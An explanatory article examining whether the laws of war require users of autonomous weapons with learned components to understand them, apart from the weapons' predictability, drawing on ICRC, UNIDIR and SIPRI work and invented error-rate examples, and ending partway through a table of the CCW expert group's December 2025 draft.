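# Operator understanding of autonomous weapons as a legal requirement separate from predictability

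## What it means to understand a weapon, and how that differs from predicting it

In debates over autonomous weapons, operator understanding is the idea that the people who fire a weapon must themselves understand how it will behave where they use it. This differs from the more familiar requirement that a weapon behave predictably. A manufacturer's engineers may be able to forecast quite accurately from test results how often a weapon will strike the wrong thing, while the crew that fires it has not seen those results. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree over whether the engineers' knowledge satisfies the laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of armed conflict, argues that it does not. The disagreement is hard to follow at first because the participants use the same words in different senses.

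### Autonomous weapons and learned components

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon fires when the measurements match a stored "target profile", for example the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular object it strikes or the exact time and place of the strike.

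A weapon need not be sophisticated to meet this definition. Landmines meet it, as do the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it). In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), 49 of them fell within its definition of an autonomous weapon. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often supervised by an operator who can call off the attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) still describes that as the general pattern, but warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where and against what they may use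 these weapons.

A learned component is a part of a weapon, such as an image classifier, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. In a typical air defence system, by contrast, a programmer has written a rule to fire if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path. To build an image classifier, developers typically collect thousands of images, label each one ("tank", "truck", "bus"), and let an algorithm adjust a model until its answers match the labels. The finished model labels new images but gives no reasons for its labels. Developers usually stop the training before they release the system, but some systems keep learning in use, so their earlier tests were run on a different version of the model.

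Autonomy and learning can occur separately. A mine is autonomous but uses no machine learning. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the opposite case of a weapon that uses learned software to detect and classify a target but is not autonomous in itself, because a human operator decides whether to fire. Most current concern is about weapons that have both properties. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that these weapons should have their own category, partly because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and says that existing treaties do not make this distinction.

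### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but its general rules apply to them. Five of these rules matter most here.

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones.
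- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions in attack** require those who plan or decide upon an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.
- **The ban on indiscriminate weapons** outlaws any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
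- **Legal review** is a state's assessment, before it adopts a weapon, of whether international law would prohibit its use; the duty appears in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Legal review and the ban on indiscriminate weapons concern a type of weapon and its normal or expected use. Distinction, proportionality and precautions bind people in each attack, in circumstances that vary, such as the traffic on the road.

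### Predictability and reliability

Reliability measures how often a system fails. Predictability is a wider concept, and in 2019 the ICRC distinguished two senses of it. The broad sense is knowing what will happen when the weapon is activated in particular circumstances, and the narrow sense is knowing the process by which it carries out its task. A weapon can be predictable in its general functioning and still break down often, and one that never fails can produce results that nobody could have foreseen.

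Neither sense of predictability specifies whose knowledge counts. The clearest approach is to call a weapon predictable to the extent that whoever has the best data can forecast its behaviour and effects. Predictability then depends on the weapon, the conditions and the test results, so a weapon can be predictable even if no soldier has read those results.

Any claim that a weapon is predictable has to specify the conditions of use. The ICRC's 2019 study stresses that predictability depends on the environment and the complexity of the task as well as on the design. A weapon that behaves predictably over open sea may become unpredictable above a harbour full of fishing boats. Even the best test data is limited, because testers cannot try every input an autonomous system might meet, or know what share of its possible outputs they have seen. Beyond the tested cases, the engineers are guessing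 too, and crew training cannot fix that.

### Understandability

Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp what a weapon will do, and when it will fail, in a particular setting. Summarising earlier UNIDIR work, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that how well operators can understand and anticipate a system depends on their own capacity and on the surroundings, so neither predictability nor understandability is a fixed quality that can be measured once for everyone. A crew that has trained on a weapon for three months understands it better than a crew seeing it for the first time. The trained crew understands it less well with ten seconds to decide than with ten minutes, and perhaps hardly at all in a city if it trained only in a desert.

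The literature often conflates understanding a weapon with predicting it. Holland Michel (2020) separates the two in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, the UNIDIR study behind much of this vocabulary, by writing that an AI system should do what we expect, "and it must do so for intelligible reasons". The ICRC's public language is less precise. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the organisation's call for a ban on "unpredictable autonomous weapons", which its representative described as weapons whose effects "the operators cannot adequately predict, anticipate". By that definition, the same weapon could be unpredictable for one crew and predictable for another. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by the campaign group Article 36, also discuss together whether weapons will do what we intend and how well their users should understand them.

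In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) compared definitions of human control from states and civil society. She found that "understanding the weapon system" recurred as an element distinct from "predictability and reliability". She added that terms like "predictability" and "understanding" have no definitive meaning and need interpreting in each application.

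Separating understanding from predictability is useful because the two problems have different remedies. If nobody can forecast what a weapon will do, the state needs more tests, a simpler weapon or a smaller area of use. If the engineers can forecast it but the crew cannot, more tests will not help the crew, who need better instructions, better displays or more practice.

### An invented example

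Suppose a loitering munition uses a learned image classifier. All the figures here are invented. In tests, the weapon detects and selects 90% of the military vehicles that come within view, both by day and at dusk. It also wrongly selects 1% of civilian vehicles by day and 8% at dusk, when headlights and long shadows cause more classification errors. An armed force sends it on two missions. For each mission, the expected number of military or civilian vehicles selected is the number of that kind within view multiplied by the corresponding rate.

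| Invented figures | By day | At dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 20 | 50 |
| Share of military vehicles selected | 90% | 90% |
| Share of civilian vehicles selected | 1% | 8% |
| Expected correct selections | 9 | 1.8 |
| Expected wrong selections | 0.2 | 4 |
| Wrong selections as a share of all | 2% | 69% |

During the day the weapon performs roughly as its makers promised. At dusk more than two thirds of its selections are civilian vehicles, although its detection rate is unchanged. Its error rate on civilian vehicles is eight times as high as during the day, and there are two and a half times as many of them, so expected wrong selections rise twentyfold. Either change alone would have had a much smaller effect. With the dusk error rate but the daytime traffic, the weapon would make 1.6 wrong selections and 9 correct ones.

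Engineers who know both error rates and the vehicle counts can forecast both missions. The weapon is therefore predictable at dusk in the sense defined above. It is less reliable then, but the engineers know by how much.

An operator who has been told only that the weapon has "90% detection" can work out that it should make 9 correct selections by day and 1.8 at dusk. The operator can work out nothing about the civilian vehicles, and so cannot predict the outcome of either mission. The figure is also easy to misread. An operator who takes "90%" to mean that one selection in ten will be wrong will be too pessimistic about the daytime mission and far too optimistic about the one at dusk, and will have no way to notice the mistake because the figure gives no indication that light matters.

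At the dusk error rate, the weapon makes more wrong selections than correct ones once there are more than about eleven civilian vehicles for every military one (0.9 divided by 0.08). By day the figure is ninety. A crew could learn these ratios in a minute, and this kind of knowledge lets a person decide whether to launch. The ratios are not legal thresholds, because distinction and proportionality would rule out most attacks long before the weapon was striking more civilians than soldiers.

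The example is optimistic in assuming that the engineers tested the weapon at dusk. If they had tested it only in daylight, they would have applied the 1% figure to the evening and forecast 0.5 wrong selections instead of four. Like the operator, they would not have known to expect more errors at dusk.

### The reverse case

A pressure mine is the reverse case. Its user can understand it completely, since it explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. In 2019 the ICRC used the anti-personnel mine to distinguish its two senses of predictability. The mine's process is highly predictable, but the consequences of laying it are highly unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it, or when. Civilian casualties from such mines led many states to prohibit them by treaty in 1997. The same ICRC study describes loitering weapons that home in on radar signals in similar terms.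 The user may know precisely which signature triggers an attack and still not know which radar will emit it, or whether a family lives next door.

Understanding a weapon is not enough to foresee its effects. A person also needs to know or control what the weapon will encounter, which is why armed forces fence off minefields and limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon stays active. SIPRI (2020), in a joint study with the ICRC, identified this unpredictability of consequences as a source of concerns about applying the law.

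The person who lays the mine still knows exactly what information is missing, namely who will walk there, and can act on that by putting up a fence or not using the mine. The operator at dusk, with the "90%" figure, does not know that anything is missing.

### Functional understanding

Understanding a weapon could mean knowing its internal workings, or it could mean something more practical. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Marijan (2025) asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. Even engineers could not meet that standard for learned components, because people cannot retrace how a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, arrived at a given output. Researchers build simpler models to approximate the original, but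 these may miss what the original does.

Functional understanding requires only knowing what triggers the weapon, what it confuses and what its limits are. A driver understands a car's brakes in this way, knowing that they take longer to stop the car on a wet road without being able to draw the hydraulics. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older defensive systems have fixed, simple target profiles (projectiles in the sky), so the operator is more likely to understand what might set the weapon off.

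With a hand-written rule, functional understanding is nearly the same as knowing how the system works. Anyone who has read the rule about speed and path can apply it to an untested case, such as a falling piece of debris. A learned classifier has no rule to read, so functional understanding of it can only be a summary of its test results and is unreliable beyond them. Human eyesight is a poor guide to how the classifier will behave in untested cases. The ICRC's 2019 study cites research in which a few small stickers made an image recognition system take a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would expect. Whether people can learn where such a system goes wrong (its error boundary) is a question for experiment.

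This is why the conditions of use matter so much for weapons with learned components. They are the targets, terrain, weather, duration and area for which the state tested and approved the weapon, and they mark the limits within which evidence supports a user's functional understanding. The user must also hold that knowledge as what psychologists call a mental model, a picture of the system from which the user can forecast its behaviour. Puscas warns that operators will need additional training methods to form suitable mental models of systems that keep learning.

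### The engineer, the legal reviewer and the user

UNIDIR's researchers describe the human role in the use of force as a chain of actors that includes political leaders, developers, commanders and operators. Three positions in this chain matter most for understanding, and each requires a different kind of knowledge.

The engineer has the training data, the code and the error rates, and months to study them, but doesn't know that two military vehicles and fifty civilian ones will be present on the evening the weapon is used.

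The legal reviewer has to judge whether the armed force can lawfully use the weapon in its normal or expected circumstances. To do that, the reviewer needs error rates broken down by condition, and enough technical understanding to ask for the dusk figures when a file contains only an average. The reviewer does not need to know how to fly the munition. In the invented case, a careful reviewer might approve the weapon for daylight only, or allow its use at dusk only in areas without civilian traffic.

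The user is anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the weapon, including the commander who picks the area and the operator who activates, supervises or stops the weapon. Users may have minutes or less, and they are the only ones of the three who can know what is on the road. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control by the user at the point of use, and that the user needs a sufficient understanding of both the weapon and its environment. The ICRC's 2025 paper also treats the legal review and the time of use separately, and says an opaque weapon may prevent people from understanding it at either stage or both.

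Users may still need to understand a weapon even if engineers measure its performance, a reviewer turns the measurements into limits, and the crew obeys them. A limit such as "only above open sea" may well work without that understanding. "Not at dusk" is harder to apply, because someone has to decide when dusk has begun and whether a dark, rainy afternoon counts. A user who knows that low light makes the weapon mistake civilian vehicles for military ones can decide sensibly, while one who knows only the wording of the limit may launch under a dark sky at three in the afternoon and still comply with the instructions.

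## Legal and policy arguments for requiring users to understand

The laws of war contain no rule that expressly requires a user to understand an autonomous weapon. People who believe this duty exists infer it from older ones, chiefly distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They argue that nobody can carry out these duties with a weapon they do not understand. The ICRC sets out the steps of this argument at length in its October 2025 paper.

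### The duties fall on people

The ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law takes effect only through what people decide and do. Some rules address those people directly, such as the rules on precautions, which apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC also objects to saying that an autonomous weapon "decides" to strike. In its view, a person always makes the decision to attack, by launching the weapon.

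In the ICRC's view, machines may perform technical tasks within an attack, such as measuring the heat of an engine, but people must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough to make it so. The second judgement requires understanding the machine, because a commander who knows nothing about an image classifier's mistakes cannot assess whether it is good enough for a particular attack.

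The ICRC argues that the engineers and the legal reviewer cannot make that judgement for her months in advance because the legal status of a target depends on circumstances that change. If an army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry troops to the front, the lorry is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, adds that expected civilian harm and expected military advantage have no common unit, so a programmer cannot set a threshold in advance for how much harm a given advantage justifies. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must keep checking whether they have to call the attack off.

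Boulanin and colleagues call it undisputed that armed forces must use autonomous weapons lawfully, and they too place the responsibility for this on people. The dispute is over how much those people must know.

### Judging every possible strike at the start

A gunner who aims at a tank judges one target at one moment. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, so it is less clear when the user must make the legal judgement. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The weapon needs no human intervention after activation, so activation is the last moment at which a person is certain to be making a judgement. The ICRC finds support in the treaty rules on landmines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks take effect as soon as soldiers lay the mine.

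Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some hold that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues prefer activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not found them yet. The knowledge of the people who launch the weapon then counts, whereas if the attack began at detection, the legal judgement might be required when nobody was watching, and it would be hard to say whose knowledge counted.

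According to the ICRC, those people have to assess the lawfulness of every possible strike, whatever may trigger it, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee. Suppose an operator launches the invented loitering munition from the previous section for two hours, with daytime traffic in the first hour and dusk traffic in the second. An operator who assumes that daytime conditions will last forecasts 0.2 wrong selections per hour, or 0.4 in total. The expected number is 4.2, more than ten times as many. Sunset is foreseeable, but the operator will account for it only if they know that the weapon performs worse in poor light.

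The ICRC accepts that nobody could assess every possible strike by an unrestricted weapon. Such an assessment becomes possible only under strict constraints on the types of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship by mistake. One that targets utility trucks converted for military use could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The crew of the submarine weapon therefore needs to know much less about its errors, and a state that cannot give its crews fuller knowledge has a reason to restrict them to targets of this kind.

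### What the user has to know

The ICRC says users must know what sensors the weapon has and how they work, how its designers defined the target profile, and what effects the weapon could have where they use it, including the effects of errors, malfunctions and tampering. Users must also know how the weapon reacts when the enemy tries to deceive it, and whether darkness, weather or electronic countermeasures degrade its performance.

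The ICRC uses precision-guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons, to show that requiring users to understand a weapon is an ordinary demand. Some of these bombs are guided by GPS and others by a laser beam. An enemy can defeat a GPS bomb with false signals and a laser-guided one with smoke. An attacker who doesn't know which kind is on the aircraft cannot judge whether using it that day would be lawful, or even whether it would work. But the attacker does not need to know how the laser seeker's circuits are laid out. The analogy therefore supports only a duty of functional understanding, which means knowing what triggers the weapon, what can confuse it and what its limits are.

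In the ICRC's most far-reaching example, a user carries out an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could trigger strikes, and which ones. The user's ignorance at launch makes the attack unlawful, even if the weapon then strikes only tanks. By this standard, the operator who launches at dusk knowing only that the weapon has "90% detection" breaks the law at launch.

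The test is less strict than it sounds because the ICRC ties it to the circumstances of use. If an operator in an empty desert is sure that no other vehicle is within fifty kilometres, nothing else can trigger a strike, so it doesn't matter what the weapon mistakes for a tank. Knowledge of the surroundings can therefore substitute for knowledge of the weapon, and an operator needs to know most about the weapon's errors where the traffic is mixed or unknown.

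Understanding a weapon sometimes gives its user only a reason not to use it. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may look alike in a sensor's measurements. A user who fully understands this still cannot tell whether the weapon will attack the one who is surrendering. This is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how well their users understand them.

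### Blind firing

The ICRC's central claim about opaque weapons is that using a weapon amounts to firing blind if its design or performance prevents the user from being able to "understand, predict or explain its output". The ICRC argues that the user, like a soldier firing blind, cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The user also cannot limit its effects, so the weapon falls under the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

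If the person conducting the legal review of an autonomous weapon cannot understand it, they cannot say how it will behave in its normal or expected circumstances, so the state has no basis for approving it. If the weapon keeps learning and its selection of targets changes, the ICRC requires a new review, because the earlier one did not cover the weapon in its changed form.

A weapon may also pass review even though its user does not understand it well enough. The ICRC says that commanders who use a weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks, even if the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature. On this view, two crews could launch the same approved munition over the same road on the same evening, and only the crew that knew about the munition's errors at dusk would be acting lawfully. No test of the munition could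 reveal this difference. The ICRC's statement is the clearest support in its paper for treating understanding as a requirement separate from the weapon's predictability.

The comparison with blind firing fits an opaque weapon whose behaviour nobody can forecast. It fits less well when engineers have measured an image classifier's errors under many conditions and given the crew the results. Unlike a soldier firing blind, the crew knows how often the classifier is wrong when it labels a vehicle a tank, even though it cannot see why the classifier applied that label to a particular vehicle.

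The ICRC's argument about swarms, groups of weapons whose joint behaviour emerges from their interaction, has a similar weakness. The ICRC says that forecasts for complex swarms would have to rest on probability distributions tied to expected inputs from the environment. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis, and concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But artillery shells also land according to a probability distribution, and that alone does not make artillery unlawful. A better reason for worry is that a swarm's distribution holds only if the battlefield supplies the inputs the engineers expected. Gunners can measure the range and the wind before they fire, but a swarm's commander may be unable to check that those inputs will occur.

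### "Or" and "and"

The ICRC's wording leaves unclear whether a weapon should be banned if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its effects, or only if the user can do none of the three. In its legal analysis, the ICRC condemns weapons that leave the user unable to "understand, predict or explain", but the treaty ban it recommends covers effects that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain. When the ICRC reissued the paper in 2026, it added an executive summary that describes the proposed ban with "or", but it kept "and" in the recommendation in the legal analysis.

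If a ban covers effects that nobody can understand, predict or explain, the natural reading is that all three must be impossible. English usually treats "or" this way after a negative, so a person who cannot read or write can do neither. If the ban instead says "understand, predict and explain", it may cover effects for which only one of the three is impossible. The version with "and" may therefore be the broader ban, although "or" looks broader at first. A lawyer defending a weapon would argue that all three must be impossible, and both wordings leave room for that argument.

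The choice makes a large difference, as three simplified cases show.

| Case | User can understand? | User can predict effects? | User can explain outputs? | Banned if one failure is enough? | Banned only if all three fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier whose crew knows its error rates and limits, but not why it labels a given vehicle as it does | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure mine on an unfenced path | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
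| Swarm whose behaviour nobody can forecast | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the ICRC's ban applied whenever a weapon's effects could not be understood, predicted or explained, it would cover almost any weapon that selects targets with a deep neural network, however well its crew knew its limits. If the ban required all three failures, a weapon that struck unpredictably could escape it because its maker could explain each strike afterwards. The ICRC probably intends neither result. It qualifies the ban with the word "sufficiently", and one version states the ban's purpose, which is to ensure that the user can be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate.

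The ICRC's closing recommendations also suggest that understanding is a means to prediction. They say users must be able to predict the weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty, which "entails the ability to understand the functioning" of the weapon. On this reading, a user who does not understand the weapon will normally also fail to predict its effects. The campaign group Article 36 similarly argues in its podcast that people who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict it, and so cannot make decent legal judgements about it. The group therefore wants a treaty to prohibit such systems.

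Explaining has no clear place in that sequence. The ICRC comes closest to giving it one when it says, in its passage on legal review, that the reviewer must be able to assess compliance with the law's requirements after an attack as well as before. An explanation would help investigators who want to know why a weapon struck a bus. On the most workable reading, using a weapon is unlawful if the user cannot understand it or predict its effects, but not merely because the user cannot explain single outputs. The ICRC does not say this, and a treaty that copied its wording would leave the point open to dispute.

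### UNIDIR's two properties

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR, treats understandability and predictability as separate properties of an AI system. A system can have either one without the other. An image classifier may do what its engineers expect on familiar kinds of images although nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. A system that follows simple written rules can still surprise the people who wrote them. Boulanin and colleagues observe that even "if x happens, do y" weapons are challenging to predict, because the consequences depend on the surroundings at the time, which the user may not know. More testing would help with the classifier only up to a point, because it would measure error rates without explaining the answers. Rereading the rules would not help with the rule-based weapon, because its user would need to know more about the surroundings.

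When UNIDIR announced its study *Mystery Machines*, it described significant ambiguity about what understanding and predictability mean, and a lack of clarity about the role of either in complying with existing law. Five years later, the ICRC wrote as though existing law settled much of the matter. States had negotiated no treaty on these weapons in between, so the ICRC's confidence rests on its own interpretation of existing law.

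Holland Michel also makes the required level depend on the use. He asks how much predictability and understandability is appropriate in any given instance, and considers their roles before, during and after a system is used. Each stage calls for different knowledge. Before an attack, a commander choosing between weapons needs to know where each one fails. During the attack, a supervising operator needs to recognise a failure as it develops, often within seconds. Afterwards, an investigator needs to know why the weapon struck what it did, and has weeks to find out.

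How much operators need to understand also depends on the weapon. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea against missiles usually has no civilians nearby. Its crew has only a few seconds to act, so they need a predictable gun far more than an understanding of its software. A munition that circles above a road for two hours gives its crew more time and encounters many more things it could mistake for a target, so they need both a predictable weapon and a good understanding of its errors.

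A legal requirement that varies in this way needs some means of determining how much understanding is enough. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short summary of the study, lists five recommendations, including agreeing on a common vocabulary, studying the factors that determine the appropriate level, and developing standard metrics to grade predictability and understandability. Another is to assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI at all. UNIDIR thus treated this as an open question, whereas a duty to understand presupposes that people can gain such an understanding. If training cannot produce it, a state can comply only by restricting the weapon or not using it.

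### Distance between the decision and the strike

Boulanin and colleagues base the user's need for knowledge on human control. They argue that to comply with the law, a person must limit a weapon's effects, which requires reasonably foreseeing how the weapon will function and what will result, so a user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an autonomous weapon in an attack. The armed force can help provide this certainty by restricting the weapon itself, for example to certain targets or a certain number of hours, by controlling the surroundings to keep civilians out, and by having a person supervise the weapon with the means to intervene.

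The three kinds of measure came out of a disagreement at an expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Some participants argued that better technology would overcome the legal difficulties, so more sophisticated weapons would need less control by the user during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements about context and value however capable the weapon is. Both groups accepted the measures as a minimum for now.

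Even optimists about technology have to accept that users need some knowledge of the weapon. In their view the user must still take all feasible precautions in choosing it, and nobody can choose sensibly between an autonomous weapon and a guided missile without knowing what each does badly. Their position reduces what the user has to know during the attack, but the user still needs much of the same knowledge beforehand.

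The study also makes an ethical argument based on "cognitive distancing". An autonomous weapon puts distance between a person's decision to use force and the consequences. This distance can be physical or in time, and it can also be a lack of understanding, because the user does not know what the weapon will strike. The overall distance tends to grow the longer the weapon is active and the larger its area, and machine learning adds to it when the software's process is opaque. A user at such a distance may feel less responsible and come to treat the machine as answerable for the result, an effect that researchers call a moral buffer.

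This gives armed forces a reason to want users who understand their weapons, whatever the law requires, but it is a weaker reason for a specific duty to understand. A user who knows every error rate of the invented munition still does not know which vehicle it will strike, so some of the distance remains. Boulanin and colleagues recognise that a strict version of the argument, in which a person must reason about each use of force, would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons that endanger people. The strict version therefore supports prohibiting these weapons, and can hardly justify permitting them on condition that their users understand them.

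### "Soldiers already use weapons they cannot explain"

The most common objection to a duty to understand is based on ordinary military practice. Infantry soldiers fire guided missiles without knowing how the seeker works, and few pilots could describe the software in their radar, yet nobody claims that they are breaking the law.

A more developed form of the objection concerns explainable AI, the techniques researchers use to make a system's outputs intelligible to people. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so a demand for explainable AI does not apply to them. Others use simple software that anyone with the manual can explain. For the remaining weapons, which are opaque, explanations mainly help the engineers who design the system and trace its faults. The people who fire it gain more from learning to work with it. An explanation could even make matters worse if the crew assumed that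 a system with an explanation was safe to trust.

These arguments succeed against a duty to know a weapon's internal workings. They also expose some loose drafting by the ICRC, which says users must understand how sensors and algorithms measure and process physical phenomena. Nobody could literally do that for a deep neural network. But the ICRC then asks whether the time of day, the weather or the enemy's countermeasures affect performance, and a crew can learn those things without studying the network.

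The appeal to practice fails against a requirement of functional understanding, because armed forces already demand such understanding. A crew carrying a laser-guided bomb, for example, has to know that smoke can block the laser. Ignorance also has different consequences when a weapon is autonomous. A soldier firing a guided missile chooses the target, so knowing little about how the missile works may lead to a miss. An autonomous weapon also selects the target, so a user who knows nothing about how it works does not know what kinds of thing it may hit. The relevant precedent is therefore the minelayer, who does not need to know the chemistry of the explosive but has to know whether a footstep can set off the mine or only a lorry can.

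### "The law asks only for reasonable anticipation"

A lawyer might accept all of this and still think the ICRC asks for too much. The rule on proportionality concerns the harm an attacker may expect, and the rule on precautions requires what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Neither rule demands certainty. Commanders rely on intelligence and maps produced by others. If the weapons office tells a commander that a munition is suitable for an area, it seems reasonable for the commander to believe it.

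The ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty" and refers to reasonably foreseeable changes. Boulanin and colleagues use almost the same standard. The parties therefore agree about how good the anticipation must be, but disagree about whether the user may simply adopt someone else's.

A commander may rely to a considerable extent on the engineers' figures. The rules do not prevent it, and an attack planned without the figures would be much worse. But she must apply them to a place the engineers never saw, and, as with the limit "not at dusk", she can do that sensibly only if she knows the reasons behind them. The duty to use information from all sources reasonably available also weakens the case for accepting a bare assurance, because if error rates exist and she can ask for them, she could have had better information than the assurance.

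The objection is more awkward for the ICRC when the crew could not have asked for the information. Suppose the armed force has the dusk figures but never distributes them. The crew's ignorance seems to excuse them under a rule that judges people by the information reasonably available to them, but it makes the attack unlawful under the ICRC's statement that activating a weapon without knowing what could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

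The two can be reconciled. The crew knew that nobody had told them what else might trigger the weapon, and a person who knows that can decline to launch. If a crew wrongly believes it has been told everything relevant, perhaps because "90%" sounded like a complete answer, the fault lies mostly with the people who briefed it. In that case, a duty to understand would be of little use unless it also obliged the state to provide the information.

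### "A good forecast is enough"

If the crew has accurate figures, it can forecast how many vehicles of each kind the munition will strike. What would the crew gain by also knowing why?

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which followed a legal conference held by US Cyber Command, lists ten questions, the first of which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Under the ban on indiscriminate weapons alone, the answer could well be yes, because the ban does not mention the reasons behind an outcome. A classifier that picked out only tanks in ten thousand realistic trials would discriminate better than most soldiers do, even if nobody could explain how.

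However, a forecast holds for conditions like those in the trials, and a user who has only the forecast may not notice when conditions have changed. In another hypothetical case, a classifier recognises self-propelled guns largely by their long barrels. Engineers test it in winter, over bare fields, and find that by day it wrongly selects 1% of civilian vehicles. In August, tractors pulling irrigation pipes appear on the same roads. At noon under a clear sky, an operator who knows only the daytime figure sees no reason to hesitate, but one who knows that the classifier confuses long protruding objects with gun barrels sees the pipes and does not launch the munition.

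A defender of the objection can say that the first operator was never able to forecast the effects in August, so the example does not apply to a user who can. That is correct, but the objection then assumes a user who can forecast the weapon's behaviour in every setting, including untested ones. For such a user, knowing the reasons for that behaviour would add nothing to the legal judgement. People do not get forecasts like that from a table of error rates. They extend the table to a new case by knowing what causes the errors, or at least which features of a scene go along with them. This is presumably what the ICRC means when it says that prediction entails understanding.

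The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is a second reason to require understanding as well as predictability. Attackers must do everything feasible to call off an attack once they learn that it would hit something other than a military objective or may harm civilians excessively. Predictions inform the decision to launch, but this duty continues afterwards. If tractors turn onto the road twenty minutes after launch, the supervising operator has to recognize, before the munition dives, that it is likely to mistake one of them for a gun. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time, but that is not much use to operators who cannot recognize when it is going wrong.

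This argument has little force in some settings. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. In the exceptions, such as a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water, a good prediction of what the weapon will do may be all the user needs. The argument is also weaker when a weapon selects and strikes targets faster than a person can react, because the operator cannot stop it. The ICRC answers that the duty to take precautions may then require the attacker to use a different weapon, if one that allows human intervention is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. Someone who knows how fast the weapon acts has to make that decision before the launch.

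Engineers could also try to make the weapon detect unfamiliar conditions and hold fire. This would reduce the operator's burden and might well work better than a tired person watching a screen. However, the ICRC holds that such technical features do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. There is a practical reason to agree, because the detector will miss some unfamiliar scenes and the user needs to know which ones.

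For learned components, the hardest problem with this defence of understanding is that the explanation of the weapon's behaviour may be wrong. Nobody programmed the classifier to rely on barrels. Engineers inferred that it does from test results, and the inference may hold for the images they tried but fail for others. A crew that has learned to watch for long pipes may relax on a road full of fuel tankers, which the classifier also mistakes for guns, for a reason the engineers have not found. Such an explanation helps users only if somebody has tested it as carefully as the weapon.

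## Texts written by states on what users must know

Existing law does not settle whether users have a duty to understand an autonomous weapon, but states could settle it by writing a new rule. The main forum for this is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties under which states ban or restrict weapons they regard as indiscriminate or needlessly injurious. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block any text.

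In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instructed a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts had to agree on content while leaving open whether it would become law. They met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as states commented.

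### The draft of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was not binding. Under a note at the top, no part had consensus until every part did. The text's clauses nevertheless differ in force, and they would still differ if a treaty copied them. Four of them concern what people know about the weapon.

| Clause | Content | Verb | Whose knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
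| III.2 | No use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" | "It is prohibited" | Names nobody |
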